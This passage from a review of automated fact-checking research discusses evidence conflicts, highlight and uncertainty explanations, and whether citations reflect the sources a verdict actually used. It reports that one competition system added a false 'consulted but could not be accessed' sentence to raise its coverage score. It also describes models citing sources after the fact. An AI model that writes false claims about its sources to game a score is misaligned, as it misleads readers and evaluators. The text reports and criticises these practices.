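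For the other 18 claims, the model gave a firm verdict and the program's validation rules overturned it. The rule for quotations accounted for the most reversals. It classified "35% of revenue goes to states" as a quotation because it parsed "states" as a verb. An explanation of that verdict would have to mention the rule, since neither the evidence nor the model produced it.

These habits vary widely between models. When ten models read the same passages, they each answered "not enough information" for 17 to 82 of the 215 claims that had a firm label. The smallest model, with 9 billion parameters, gave that answer least often, while a 122-billion-parameter model from the same family gave it for 28 claims.

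### When stored knowledge and evidence disagree

When facts change over time, what a model learned in training can conflict with the evidence it is given. Schuster and colleagues give the example "Halep failed to ever win a Wimbledon title", which was true until the tennis player Simona Halep won in July 2019. A model trained before then would have stored the old answer. A model trained soon afterwards might have too, because most of its training data would predate the final. Disputed facts can also cause conflict. A model's training data may contain far more text from one side of a border dispute, while the passage it is given comes from the other.

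Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, tested which source wins. They asked seven models about each claim several times without evidence and recorded whether the answers were right and whether they were consistent. Models that had been right then received misleading evidence, which GPT-4o had made by swapping names or reversing the meaning of the real evidence. Models that had been wrong received the real evidence. These are the results for claims on which a model had given the same answer every time:

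| Model | Stayed right despite misleading evidence | Changed from wrong to right given accurate evidence |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 41% |
| Mistral-7B | 72% | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56% | 44% |
| Qwen3-32B | 51% | 30% |
| Phi-4 | 49% | 43% |
| GPT-4o mini | 40% | 25% |
| Llama 3 8B | 30% | 31% |

The second column of figures is more troubling because no model followed accurate evidence even half the time when it had been consistently wrong beforehand. Some of the evidence may have been hard to interpret, but a fact-checker that can't correct its errors when given accurate evidence is of little use for the claims where evidence matters most. Evidence helped more when a model had been uncertain. When DeepSeek-V3 had wavered between answers and was wrong, accurate evidence corrected it 67% of the time. Mistral's figures are based on few claims because it seldom gave the same answer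 every time.

Llama 3 8B was more easily misled than corrected. Misleading evidence changed its answer from right to wrong 70% of the time, while accurate evidence corrected it 31% of the time.

Researchers disagree about what a model should do when the evidence contradicts its stored knowledge. Deng and colleagues want the verdict to depend on the evidence alone, so their ideal model would follow a forged passage as readily as a real one. Sun, Shang and colleagues count following a forged passage as a failure. Both positions have some merit, because stored knowledge goes out of date and the web is full of bad evidence. A professional fact-checker who read a passage that contradicted everything she knew would look for another source, and an automated system could do the same. It could also run each claim once without evidence and tell readers when the evidence had reversed its answer, which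 would take one extra call to the model.

The models were more likely to accept evidence about new events. Sun, Shang and colleagues collected claims about events in 2024 and 2025 and kept the 3,995 that models got wrong without evidence. The models were generally better at correcting missing or outdated knowledge than confident mistakes. All the claims were true, however, so a model that tends to accept any evidence it is given would do well. Earlier research that Hagström and colleagues cite found that systems with retrieval struggle most with facts that change.

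### How models use real search results

Conflicts built for an experiment are neater than real ones. Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues (2024), in *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, therefore built DRUID, a dataset of 5,490 claim-evidence pairs. Most of its 1,329 claims come from fact-checking sites, including PolitiFact, Science Feedback and FactCheckNI. Each claim has up to five pieces of evidence. One is the summary from the original fact-check, and the others are paragraphs from pages that Google and Bing returned, ranked by a commercial model.

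Two annotators judged whether each piece of retrieved evidence was relevant and whether it supported the claim, refuted it or was insufficient. About half of the evidence had no clear stance or wasn't enough to settle the claim. The annotators agreed much less about some sources than others. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, they reached 0.80 for the Indian site Factly but only 0.50 for FactCheckNI. When people disagree about what a passage shows, it isn't obvious how a model should use it.

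In CounterFact, a popular artificial dataset, 97% of the supporting evidence contradicted the answer Llama 3.1 8B gave without evidence. In DRUID, which contains real search results, the figure was 58%. Hagström and colleagues describe such conflicts as rare in real search results. That is hard to reconcile with 58%, although the conflicts are clearly less common than in the artificial data.

To measure how much a model uses evidence, the researchers compare the probabilities it gives to "true", "false" and "none" with and without the evidence. They divide each change by the largest change possible in that direction. If supporting evidence raises the probability of "true" from 0.6 to 0.8, the increase is 0.2 out of a possible 0.4, which scores 0.5. A change in the wrong direction counts as negative. The average over the three labels ranges from −1 to 1.

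On the artificial datasets, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B followed supporting evidence strongly, but refuting evidence often made them less likely to reject a claim. On DRUID, evidence rarely had this reverse effect, but the models also followed supporting evidence less. The artificial datasets had therefore exaggerated both how well and how badly models use evidence. Llama followed the evidence more than Pythia did on every dataset.

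No single feature of a passage predicted whether a model would use it. Similar wording in the claim and the evidence made little difference, nor did references to outside sources, which human readers tend to find reassuring. Llama was less likely to follow long refuting passages. Both models followed refuting evidence more when it came from a fact-checking site, perhaps because such articles discuss the claim directly and state a conclusion. If that is the reason, a system could appear to use evidence well mainly because the evidence already contained a verdict, and do worse with the primary sources that professional fact-checkers prefer. These are correlations from two small models, one already old when the study appeared, so the pattern needs testing on newer models.

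### Can highlights show which source a model used?

Highlights seem well suited to showing whether a model used the evidence, because they could mark the words that influenced the model. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (Sun, Atanasova and colleagues, 2025) tests whether highlights do this.

The test needs questions for which the researchers know where the answer came from. They used short factual questions and passages that contradict what the model has stored, so that the answer itself reveals the source. Asked where the football club Newport County has its headquarters, a model should answer "Newport" from memory. There were four kinds of test case:

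- **Conflicting:** a passage places the club's headquarters in Ankara.
- **Irrelevant:** a passage is about a wrestling company in Santiago.
- **Double-conflicting:** one passage places the club in Ankara and another in Calgary.
- **Mixed:** the passage about Santiago comes with the one about Ankara.

If the model answers "Ankara", it used the passage about Ankara, and good highlights should make that clear.

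The researchers compared four ways of scoring words. Feature ablation blanks out one word at a time and measures how much the answer's score changes. Integrated gradients starts from a blank input, brings the real one in gradually, and adds up each word's effect along the way. The third method uses attention weights, which determine how much a model draws on each word. A model has many small components called attention heads, each with its own weights, and this method uses the weights from the most influential head. MechLight, the team's own method, looks for the head that did most to favour the model's answer over the rival answer, and highlights the words that this head attended to.

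One measure was how much the five highest scores in a passage helped predict whether the model had used the passage or its memory. In the conflicting cases, scores from feature ablation typically removed about 20% of the uncertainty, those from MechLight about 17%, and those from integrated gradients and attention around 9%. When the task was to predict which of two passages the model had used, MechLight's scores removed 25% and feature ablation's 18%.

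Integrated gradients could be particularly misleading. When a model had taken its answer from a single conflicting passage, the method usually ranked the answer word around third. But its highlights looked much the same whether or not the model had used the passage. A reader who saw "Ankara" highlighted would naturally take it as proof that the model had relied on that word. Integrated gradients and attention also do well on the usual tests of faithfulness, which a later section examines.

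All four methods got worse as passages grew longer. With two long passages, feature ablation and integrated gradients tended to favour the later one, and the two attention-based methods favoured the earlier one, even after the researchers swapped the passages. In many failures, the highlights were useless to a reader because they fell on "The", a nearby name or the question itself.

MechLight's lead should also be discounted somewhat. The method needs both candidate answers as input, and it uses a different head depending on whether the model answered from the passage or from memory. Choosing the head therefore already requires the information that the highlights are supposed to reveal. The five models had between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and included GPT-2 XL, from 2019. Larger models may use many heads to produce an answer, which would make a method that picks one less informative.

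Fact-checking is harder to test than these questions because a verdict of "refuted" could come from the evidence or from the model's memory, whereas "Ankara" can only have come from the passage. Sun, Atanasova and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a reliable way to test highlights when the evidence and the model's memory agree. They would agree on the windmill meme if the model had learned in training that it was misleading. Highlighting the words "Factually Inaccurate" would then show readers a good reason for the verdict, but not whether the model had relied on it.

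## How are written explanations produced?

Highlighted words leave readers to work out how the evidence relates to the claim. A written explanation can explain this, but its content depends on what the system is given. Early systems summarised fact-checks already written by people. Later ones write from source documents, although many still receive the verdict in advance.

### Summarising a finished fact-check

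Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Fact Checking Explanations*, treated explanation as a summarisation task. They used PolitiFact articles, which averaged 39 sentences and came with a separate summary of about four sentences. Their system received the claim and the article without its summary, and had to pick the four sentences that best explained the verdict.

To make training examples, a program found the four sentences in each article that overlapped most with the summary's wording. The researchers then trained DistilBERT, a small language model, to recognise such sentences. They also trained a joint version that both chose sentences and predicted PolitiFact's six-level rating. Its training minimised a weighted sum of the errors in the two tasks, with a weight of 0.9 for choosing sentences and 0.1 for predicting the rating. These weights put the two errors on roughly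 the same scale.

One claim was that Gwen Moore was Wisconsin's most absent member of Congress and had missed nearly 17% of House votes in one quarter of 2012. PolitiFact rated it mostly true but noted some cherry-picking, because Moore had missed a far smaller share of votes over a longer period. The version trained only to pick sentences ended its explanation with the article's question about whether Moore was the most absent member, and left out the answer. The joint version included the answer and the share of votes she missed over the whole session, about 7%.

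The joint version matched the wording of PolitiFact's summaries slightly less closely, but three annotators who ranked explanations for 40 claims preferred it overall. They often disagreed, so this is weak evidence. In another test, pairs of annotators read an explanation and judged whether the claim was true or false. Both annotators judged correctly for 40% of PolitiFact's own summaries, 30% of the joint version's explanations and 24% of the other version's. Accuracy was low even for the human summaries, probably because many of the claims were partly true and because the dataset leaves out sentences that state the rating.

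The larger problem is that this method needs an article that exists only after someone has checked the claim, which is why Truong and Tian (2026), in *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026*, call the set-up unrealistic. By the time PolitiFact publishes, a journalist has found the evidence, decided which parts matter and explained how they lead to the verdict.

Research on summaries is still useful, though. *Benchmarking the Generation of Fact Checking Explanations* (2023) found that summaries improved when the claim guided the choice of content, and again when the system extracted sentences before rewriting them. Systems that write from source documents often work this way too.

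### Writing from the evidence

JustiLM, which Fengzhu Zeng and Wei Gao introduced in 2024, writes a short justification from retrieved documents. It uses finished fact-checks only during training, as an extra guide, so it can explain a claim that nobody has fact-checked. It therefore has to select the facts that matter and connect them to the verdict, which a journalist had already done for the earlier system.

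*Can LLMs Automate Fact-Checking Article Writing?* (Sahnan, Corney and colleagues, 2025) presents QRAFT, a system for writing full fact-checking articles. One model extracts facts from the documents and plans an outline, a second writes a draft, and a third generates questions for the second to use in improving it. QRAFT scored higher than JustiLM on automatic measures, but professional fact-checkers preferred articles written by people. According to *SourceMinds at CheckThat! 2026* (Hasan, Anik and colleagues, 2026), the fact-checkers found that such systems present relevant, correctly sourced facts but don't build an argument from them to the verdict.

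CheckThat!, a research competition on fact-checking, added article writing as Task 3 in 2026 (Struß, Schellhammer and colleagues, 2026, *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab*). A system receives a claim, the fact-checkers' verdict and the documents they consulted, and writes a full article with citations. The test set had 1,158 claims with an average of 7.8 documents each, and the human-written articles averaged 2,105 words.

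Task 3 is closer to a fact-checker's work than summarising a finished article is, but it tests drafting more than fact-checking, because someone has already found the evidence and reached the verdict. A system handling a new claim would have to do both before drafting, and could make mistakes in either.

### The DS@GT pipeline

Truong and Tian's entry, from the DS@GT team at Georgia Tech, came third of nine. Only one of its four stages uses a language model to write.

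The first stage cleans the evidence. A program sets aside documents with fewer words than the claim as empty, and documents whose similarity to the claim is below 0.25 as boilerplate, such as menus and cookie notices. The model that measures similarity processes only the first 256 tokens of each document, while the median document in the development data had 867 words. The program could therefore set aside a long report as boilerplate if the relevant passage comes after those first 256 tokens.

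The second stage groups documents that cover the same point and selects the sentences in each group that are most similar to the claim. It takes at least one sentence from every document left after cleaning, so a single article that contradicts a large group of similar ones is still represented. But the program could easily drop a sentence that qualifies the one before it, because the qualifying sentence may not resemble the claim.

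In the third stage, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, receives the claim, the name of the person who made it, the fact-checkers' rating and the selected sentences. It writes an article that leads to that rating. Truong and Tian call this "verdict anchoring". A limit of 1,024 tokens keeps the article to less than half the average length of the human-written ones.

In the last stage, a program repairs citations. It fixes misplaced brackets and replaces file names with web addresses. If the article mentions a document without citing it properly, the program adds a citation at the end. It also adds a sentence that lists the first-stage documents it had set aside and says they "were consulted but could not be accessed".

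That sentence is false for any page that the program opened and judged irrelevant. Truong and Tian say they added it to raise the score, and they acknowledge that it doesn't reflect real use of those sources. In a published article, the sentence would mislead anyone trying to repeat the check.

The table compares DS@GT with the organisers' baseline, which was a single prompt to GPT-5 mini, and with SourceMinds, the system by Hasan and colleagues.

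| Measure (from 0 to 1) | What it rewards | Baseline | DS@GT | SourceMinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Statements that follow from the human article, and the reverse | 0.298 | 0.295 | 0.245 |
| Citation precision | Sentences whose cited sources support them and are all needed | 0.223 | 0.240 | 0.337 |
| Citation recall | Sentences whose cited sources together support them | 0.240 | 0.276 | 0.339 |
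| Evidence coverage | Citing as many of the supplied documents as possible | 0.329 | 0.902 | 0.394 |
| Mean | | 0.272 | 0.428 | 0.329 |

Nearly all of DS@GT's lead comes from evidence coverage. Without that measure, the averages would be 0.25 for the baseline, 0.27 for DS@GT and 0.31 for SourceMinds. Struß and colleagues had planned to count only documents that an article cited correctly, but Hasan and colleagues describe a final measure that counts any citation. An article that lists sources without using them therefore scores as well on coverage as one that discusses them carefully.

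Both teams interpret the low entailment scores as a failure to reproduce the fact-checkers' reasoning. That is probably part of the explanation, given what the experts said about QRAFT, but length may also matter. SourceMinds's articles were only 250 to 450 words long, so they couldn't include everything in a 2,100-word article, even if their reasoning was good.

### What happens when the verdict comes first?

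Truong and Tian tested verdict anchoring on 200 development claims. Replacing a plain prompt with one that included the rating raised citation precision from 0.05 to 0.21 and recall from 0.14 to 0.30. Entailment hardly changed (0.298 to 0.311). They suggest that a model cites its sources better when it doesn't also have to work out the verdict. A model given the verdict may also pick sentences that fit it, which are easier to cite.

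Human fact-checkers also write their articles after reaching a verdict, but they know why they reached it and can change it if they find a flaw in the argument while writing. DS@GT's model is given a verdict that it didn't choose and can't change, so its article can offer reasons why the verdict might be right but can't explain how it was reached.

This matters little when a professional has reached the correct verdict, but much more when the verdict comes from an error-prone automated system like SkillCheck. A writing model anchored to that system's verdicts would produce a fluent, cited defence of each mistake. If it had to defend a verdict of "true" for the windmill meme, it could quote Hughes accurately but omit the part about good sites, much as the meme did.

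Other systems have the same design. *Multilingual, Multimodal Pipeline for Creating Authentic and Structured Fact-Checked Claim Dataset* describes a prompt that supplies the verdict and requires reasoning that ends in a "label-consistent conclusion". A language model rated the explanations highly for coherence, correctness and completeness. These ratings are reassuring for a dataset of claims that professionals have already checked, but they don't show what the system would write if the verdict were wrong.

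SourceMinds has a partial safeguard. Before writing, a planning model must list the points that support the verdict and any evidence that conflicts with it. The writing model then receives a prompt to explain the conflict, with the instruction "do not rationalize the stated verdict". The instruction is sensible, but Hasan and colleagues report no test of whether the models follow it. The competition's scores wouldn't show this either, because all the verdicts came from professionals and an article that disagreed with them would probably lose points for entailment. A better test would be to give the system wrong verdicts on purpose and count how often the article reports the conflict.

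A system can also write its reasons before it chooses a verdict. In *Entailed Opinion Matters* (2025), language models write justifications from the evidence, and a smaller model learns to predict the verdict from them. This raised macro-F1 by up to 29% over the baseline on one dataset and 44% on another. Prompting models to use the justifications without that training worked poorly. In a 2018 study cited by Atanasova and colleagues, however, writing the explanation first improved the explanation but made the label less accurate.

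When a model generates its reasons before its verdict, the reasons can affect the verdict, but they may not. In the earlier Labor Day example, a model generated a correct argument that a claim was refuted and then labelled the claim "supported".

### Explaining the model's uncertainty

The written justification for the windmill claim gave reasons why the claim was false, but not why the system was only 31% certain. An explanation of that uncertainty might be more useful to a reader deciding whether to rely on the verdict, because it could identify the evidence that needs rechecking.

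Sun, Warren and colleagues (2025) developed CLUE, a method for writing this kind of explanation, in *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*. CLUE appears in the part of Sun's thesis that uses highlights to make written explanations more faithful. It takes a claim and two or three passages of evidence, and works in three stages.

First, it measures the model's uncertainty. The model gives each of three labels a raw score, and the softmax formula converts these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The uncertainty u is the entropy of these probabilities, −Σ P(y) log P(y), as in the windmill experiment.

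Suppose the model gives "supported" a probability of 0.05, "refuted" 0.80 and "not enough information" 0.15. With natural logarithms, u = −(0.05 ln 0.05 + 0.80 ln 0.80 + 0.15 ln 0.15), or about 0.61. The highest possible value is ln 3, about 1.10. The table adds two less certain cases.

| Supported | Refuted | Not enough information | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.61 |
| 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 1.01 |
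| 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 1.01 |

The last two rows have the same entropy but call for different responses. In the second row, the model is uncertain between opposite verdicts, so a reader should look for a conflict in the evidence. In the third, it is uncertain whether the evidence is sufficient, so a reader should look for more evidence.

A percentage based on entropy can also look alarmingly low. One simple conversion, 1 − u/ln 3, would give the first row a certainty of 44%, although the model assigned "refuted" a probability of 80%.

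In the second stage, CLUE looks for the phrases that mattered most to the model's answer. It compares the claim with each passage and the passages with each other. For each comparison, it finds the attention head in the model's final layer that most influenced the answer, and uses that head's weights to measure how strongly each word in one text is linked to each word in the other. A clustering algorithm groups closely linked words, and neighbouring words in a group become a phrase. CLUE keeps the three highest-scoring pairs of phrases.

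Another model, GPT-4o in the main experiments, then labels each pair as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated. The labels therefore don't come from the model that gave the verdict, although the phrases are taken from inside it. If the windmill experiment used the same set-up, it may have been GPT-4o that mislabelled the "never generate" headline as agreeing with the claim.

In the last stage, CLUE prompts the original model with the labelled pairs and three worked examples to state its verdict and explain how each pair affected its confidence. A second version also steers the model's attention while it writes. In the 100 attention heads whose removal changes the model's uncertainty most, it cuts the weight on words outside the chosen phrases to a hundredth, then rescales the weights.

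For the windmill claim, an explanation of the verdict might read: "This is false because a turbine at a good site repays the energy used to build it within three years." An explanation of the uncertainty might read: "The three-year figure conflicts with the claim and raised my certainty that it is false. The words 'never generate' agree with the claim and lowered it." A reader could look up "never generate", find the headline and discount the conflict. But the second explanation doesn't include the missing middle of the quotation, and someone who only wants to know about windmills would probably prefer the first.

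CLUE also explains only uncertainty that comes from agreements and conflicts in the evidence. Sun and colleagues note that a model may also be uncertain because evidence is missing, the model lacks knowledge of the subject, or the evidence contradicts its stored knowledge. The windmill score might have been low because the claim says "could", which makes it literally true of some sites, and a pair of conflicting phrases might not reveal that.

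### How well does CLUE work?

Sun and colleagues tested CLUE with three open models of 9 to 14 billion parameters on 600 health claims from the HealthVer dataset and 600 claims from DRUID. For comparison, they asked the same models to find the important phrases themselves and explain their uncertainty.

Faithfulness was tested by inserting a random adjective or adverb into the claim or evidence, twelve times for each claim. The test measured how much each added word changed the model's entropy and checked whether the explanation mentioned that word. A faithful explanation should mention the words that changed the entropy most. The score, from −1 to 1, is the correlation between the change in entropy and whether the word was mentioned.

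Ordinary prompting scored between −0.13 and −0.03, so its explanations were slightly more likely to mention words that had little effect. CLUE with steering scored between 0.02 and 0.10, which is the right direction but a very weak relationship, since even a correlation of 0.10 accounts for only about 1% of the variation. Four of the six scores for CLUE with steering were statistically significant, but the test treated the twelve insertions for each claim as independent, which probably overstates the certainty of the results.

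The explanations often left out the phrases they were supposed to discuss. In the main experiments, they mentioned at most 44% of the supplied pairs of phrases, and in that best case more than half of the pairs they mentioned weren't among those supplied. But they fit the verdicts better than explanations from ordinary prompting did. With Qwen2.5-14B on DRUID, a separate model judged that 77% of the steered explanations supported the stated verdict, compared with 60% of the ordinary ones.

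Some of the problems start with the phrases. Sun and colleagues inspected 150 pairs and found that 35 contained an incomplete or vague phrase, such as "D" instead of "vitamin D". GPT-4o labelled 129 of the pairs correctly, and 13 of its 21 errors reached the finished explanations. A reader who saw one of those errors couldn't tell which model had made it. Larger models may do better, but the method needs access to a model's internal workings, so outside researchers can't use it on closed commercial models.

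In the human evaluation, 12 people ranked explanations for 40 claims. Each claim had three explanations, one from ordinary prompting and one from each version of CLUE. Participants ranked CLUE's explanations first for helpfulness about 73% of the time and for overall quality about 68% of the time. Sun and colleagues describe this as a consistent preference for CLUE.

These figures appear to combine the two versions of CLUE. If so, participants who chose at random would have put a CLUE explanation first about 67% of the time, which makes the result for overall quality almost exactly what chance would produce and the result for helpfulness only a little better. The average ranks also suggest a small difference. For overall quality, they were 1.97 for ordinary prompting, 1.91 for CLUE and 1.93 for CLUE with steering, where 1 is best and 3 is worst.

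Participants seldom agreed with each other either. On a scale where 0 is no agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, 16 of the 20 scores were below 0.1. People may want different things from an explanation, or the three texts may have been too similar to rank.

The main reason to explain uncertainty is to help people notice when a verdict is wrong, and ranking explanations doesn't show whether they do that either. The Copenhagen researchers tested this separately in the experiment with 208 people that included the windmill claim.

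## Which evidence did the verdict rest on?

A citation in an automated fact-check seems to imply both that the source backs the sentence and that the system used the source to reach its verdict, but either can be true without the other. Citation support is whether a cited source backs the sentence that cites it. Evidence contribution is how much a piece of evidence changed the model's verdict.

In the windmill meme example, the PolitiFact passage supports a sentence about the three-year payback, but the model might have rejected the meme without that passage. The words "Factually Inaccurate" in the other passage may have decided the verdict, even if the explanation doesn't cite them.

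An ordinary reader mainly needs citation support. Evidence contribution matters more to an editor deciding whether a verdict still stands after one of its sources publishes a correction.

### Hiding a citation to test it

The usual automatic test of citation support takes one sentence and the passage it cites, and uses a language model to judge whether the passage implies the sentence. This works badly for sentences that depend on their neighbours, such as "Such posts are typically part of a long-running scam". Xing and colleagues proposed a test in 2024 that keeps the sentence in its setting:

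1. A language model receives a claim, the correct verdict and a set of numbered passages, and writes an explanation that cites them.
2. A program picks one passage and removes its number wherever the explanation cites it.
3. An annotator reads the passage and the whole explanation, and marks every sentence that should cite the passage.

The score compares the annotator's marks with the citations the program removed. Suppose the explanation for the scam post about Facebook donating money for shares of a photograph cited the passage about Facebook's donations in sentences 2 and 4, and the annotator marks sentences 2, 3 and 4. Two of the three marks match, so precision is 2/3, or 0.67. The annotator found both original citations, so recall is 2/2, or 1. F1 combines precision and recall, giving 2 × (0.67 × 1) / (0.67 + 1) = 0.80.

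A correct citation can get a low score. The annotator may have marked sentence 3 because it repeats the point in sentence 2, or because the model should have cited the passage there and didn't. A citation can also get a high score when the passage doesn't support the sentence. If sentence 2 said that Facebook never gives money to sick children, an annotator would easily match it to the right passage, although the passage says only that shares don't trigger donations. The test is better at catching misplaced citations than exaggerated claims.

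Xing and colleagues ran it on 100 claims with 68 annotators, five per claim. GPT-4's explanations scored 0.74 at best, GPT-3.5's 0.53 and Llama 2's 0.49. These are 2023 models, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

The annotators also rated each explanation's helpfulness from 0 to 100. When people had selected the evidence, GPT-3.5's explanations got the highest average rating, 72 against 67 for GPT-4's, but GPT-3.5's citations scored lower (0.52 against 0.63). Readers therefore can't judge whether an explanation's citations are in the right place by how helpful it seems.

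### Did people select better evidence than GPT-4?

In the same paper, the human annotators scored GPT-4's explanations higher when GPT-4 had selected the evidence (0.74) than when people had (0.63), although the abstract calls human-curated evidence "essential for generating better explanations".

Xing and colleagues attribute the difference to coverage. The annotators tested only one random passage per claim, because testing them all would have taken too long. Language models then repeated the task with every passage, and they favoured the human-selected evidence. These are the F1 scores for GPT-4's explanations:

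| Who marked the sentences | Passages tested per claim | Evidence selected by people | Evidence selected by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | One | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4 | One | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4 | All | 0.67 | 0.60 |

The reversal for GPT-4's explanations came from the change of annotator, not from testing more passages per claim. All six language models that served as annotators, including GPT-4, already favoured the human-selected evidence when they tested one passage per claim, and GPT-4's gap stayed at 0.07 when it tested every passage. Testing every passage mattered more for explanations written by weaker models. With GPT-4 as annotator, it raised the advantage of human-selected evidence for GPT-3.5's explanations from 0.03 to 0.11.

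On the single passages, GPT-4 found nearly all the removed citations, with a recall of 0.96 or 0.97, whether people or GPT-4 had selected the evidence. But it also marked many other sentences, so its precision was 0.59 with human-selected evidence and 0.50 with its own. GPT-4 had selected about five passages per claim, compared with about three for people, and the explanations based on its selections were longer. A longer explanation based on overlapping passages has more sentences that could reasonably carry any given citation, so it loses points even if every citation is sound.

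The paper's most striking comparison has a similar weakness. With GPT-4 as annotator, 31% of its explanations passed as fully attributed when people selected the evidence, but only 9% did when GPT-4 selected it. An explanation with more passages has more chances to fail. If every passage had the same chance of passing, going from three passages to five would alone lower the pass rate from 31% to about 15%. Human selection may still help, but most of the gap could come from the number of passages.

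It is less clear why people preferred the explanations based on GPT-4's selection. GPT-4 may have chosen passages that each make a separate point, which would make the citations easier to match, while the human annotators may have chosen passages that have to be read together. Whatever the reason, "essential" is too strong a word for evidence that human and automatic annotators disagree on.

### Citations in systems that search

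The explanations in that test drew on a few short passages. Systems that search the web have to keep track of many long pages, and results on how well they do this vary widely across studies from 2025 and 2026.

*Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues in which the cited sources did not support about 30% of the statements GPT-4o made with web search. *DeepTRACE* (2025) audited three public search engines that write answers and found citation accuracy of 40% to 68%. Yet *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) quotes figures of 78% for OpenAI's research agent and 94% for Claude with search on another benchmark.

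In the largest recent comparison, *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026), 14 models searched the web and wrote cited reports on research questions from two benchmarks. A program then opened each cited page, and a language model judged whether the page was relevant and whether it supported the sentence that cited it.

| Model | Link worked | Page was relevant | Page supported the sentence |
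|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99% | 96% | 77% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98% | 92% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 84% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 81% | 49% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 94% | 48% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99% | 87% | 39% |

A reader who skims a linked page will usually find the right subject, but may have to read closely to discover that the particular fact isn't there. For a claim about unemployment, for example, the page might be a genuine statistical bulletin for a different month.

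Support also fell as the models searched more. GPT-5.4's score dropped from 79% with a limit of two tool calls to 17% with a limit of 150, and Claude Opus 4.6's from 80% to 58%. Onweller and colleagues suggest that models confuse facts from different pages when they have too many to combine. This is worrying for fact-checking, which usually benefits from thorough searching.

However, the scoring method probably makes the results look worse than they are. It scored each source separately, so if a sentence combined facts from two pages and cited both, each citation could fail even though the two pages together supported the whole sentence. It also applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, even if the source was meant to support only some of them. Reports based on more pages are likely to contain more sentences of both kinds. The models date from early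 2026 or before, and newer ones may do better.

A system can also look much more reliable in a study that reports only citation precision than in one that reports only citation recall. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, tested AI-Q, an open research system from Nvidia, on 50 questions. Its citation precision was 88%, so most of the citations it gave were good. Its citation recall was only 65%, so about a third of the sentences that needed support didn't have enough. (Recall in the masking test is a different measure, the share of removed citations that an annotator finds.)

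Hirsch and colleagues also traced where the errors began. In systems like AI-Q, some agents search, some take notes, and one writes the report. A finding can change or lose its citation each time one agent summarises another's work. On a smaller set of 20 questions, about 85% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports began with the agent that writes the report. Roughly 30% of that agent's errors were statements that its notes didn't support. In the rest, the notes supported the statement, but the citation was missing or incomplete, or the statement relied on a note that had no source.

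An editor would handle these errors differently, adding a link to a true statement that lacks a citation but removing an invented statistic. Giving the writing agent extracts from the original pages instead of another agent's notes raised precision from 88% to 94% and recall from 65% to 70%, although the gain in recall is close to the margin of error. A fact-checking agent could work from extracts too, and its readers could compare them directly with the source.

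### Good citations to unused sources

A system can also revise its citations after writing the text so that they support it better. In the CheckThat! competition, the SourceMinds system by Hasan and colleagues audited the citations in each finished draft. But a source that the system adds at that stage can't have influenced the sentence that cites it.

In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) use the term "post-rationalisation" for a model answering from memory and then looking for a source to cite. Their example is the question of Germany's capital, with one document stating that the capital is Berlin and another that Berlin has the best nightlife. Citing the nightlife document would be a visible mistake. But if the model answers from memory and cites the document about the capital, it produces the same text as a model that read the answer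 there.

Under one definition, a citation is faithful only if the model retrieved the cited document, the document supports the statement, and the document causally influenced the statement. Most evaluations check only whether the document supports the statement.

Researchers tested for post-rationalisation in Command R+, a model that its developer trained to answer with citations. The model first answered questions from five passages. The researchers then added a short phrase from each answer to a different passage and ran the model again. It now cited the altered passage 57% of the time if it had identified that passage as relevant but hadn't cited it before, compared with 12% if the passage was random.

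In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test with a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. When the researchers added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, even though the Ledger article was still available.

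This happened for 9% to 15% of cited sentences on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 3% on a set based on other web pages. Other researchers had trained three search agents from the same model by rewarding correct answers, and those agents did no better. That makes sense, because the reward didn't depend on which source the agent cited.

Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that once the words are in the plot summary, a model that cites it could instead be following the instruction to answer from the passages. The test shows that matching words can lead a model to cite a passage, but not that the original answer came from memory. The result still matters for fact-checking, because a model may cite a page that repeats a claim's wording instead of the page with the evidence.

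In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, Van Dort and Heuss (2026) studied what inside Llama 3.1 8B causes it to cite a document. They gave it simple questions, such as what the capital of Uganda is, with either a relevant document or an irrelevant one. They copied internal values from one run into the other to see which made a citation appear or disappear. The values at the word "Uganda" in the question had a strong effect, which suggests that the model cites a document partly because it mentions the same name as the question. The values at the answer mattered less than the researchers had expected.

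The researchers also strengthened the relevant parts of the model by 20%, which restored more than 90% of the citations it had wrongly left out and had almost no effect on whether its answers were correct. This is good evidence that citing and answering are partly separate processes in this model. The role of names is less certain, because the irrelevant documents were about other subjects. A document that mentioned Uganda but not its capital would have been a harder test.

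### Removing evidence to measure its contribution

Citations can't show what a verdict depended on, so researchers change the evidence and see whether the verdict changes. In their deletion test, Deng and colleagues removed the sentences that a model cited. Bussotti, Baraldi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Role of Evidence in Data-Driven Fact-Checking*, score every piece of evidence. Their program runs the fact-checker many times on the same claim with different subsets of the evidence, then uses an established method, either SHAP or LIME, to estimate how much each piece contributed.

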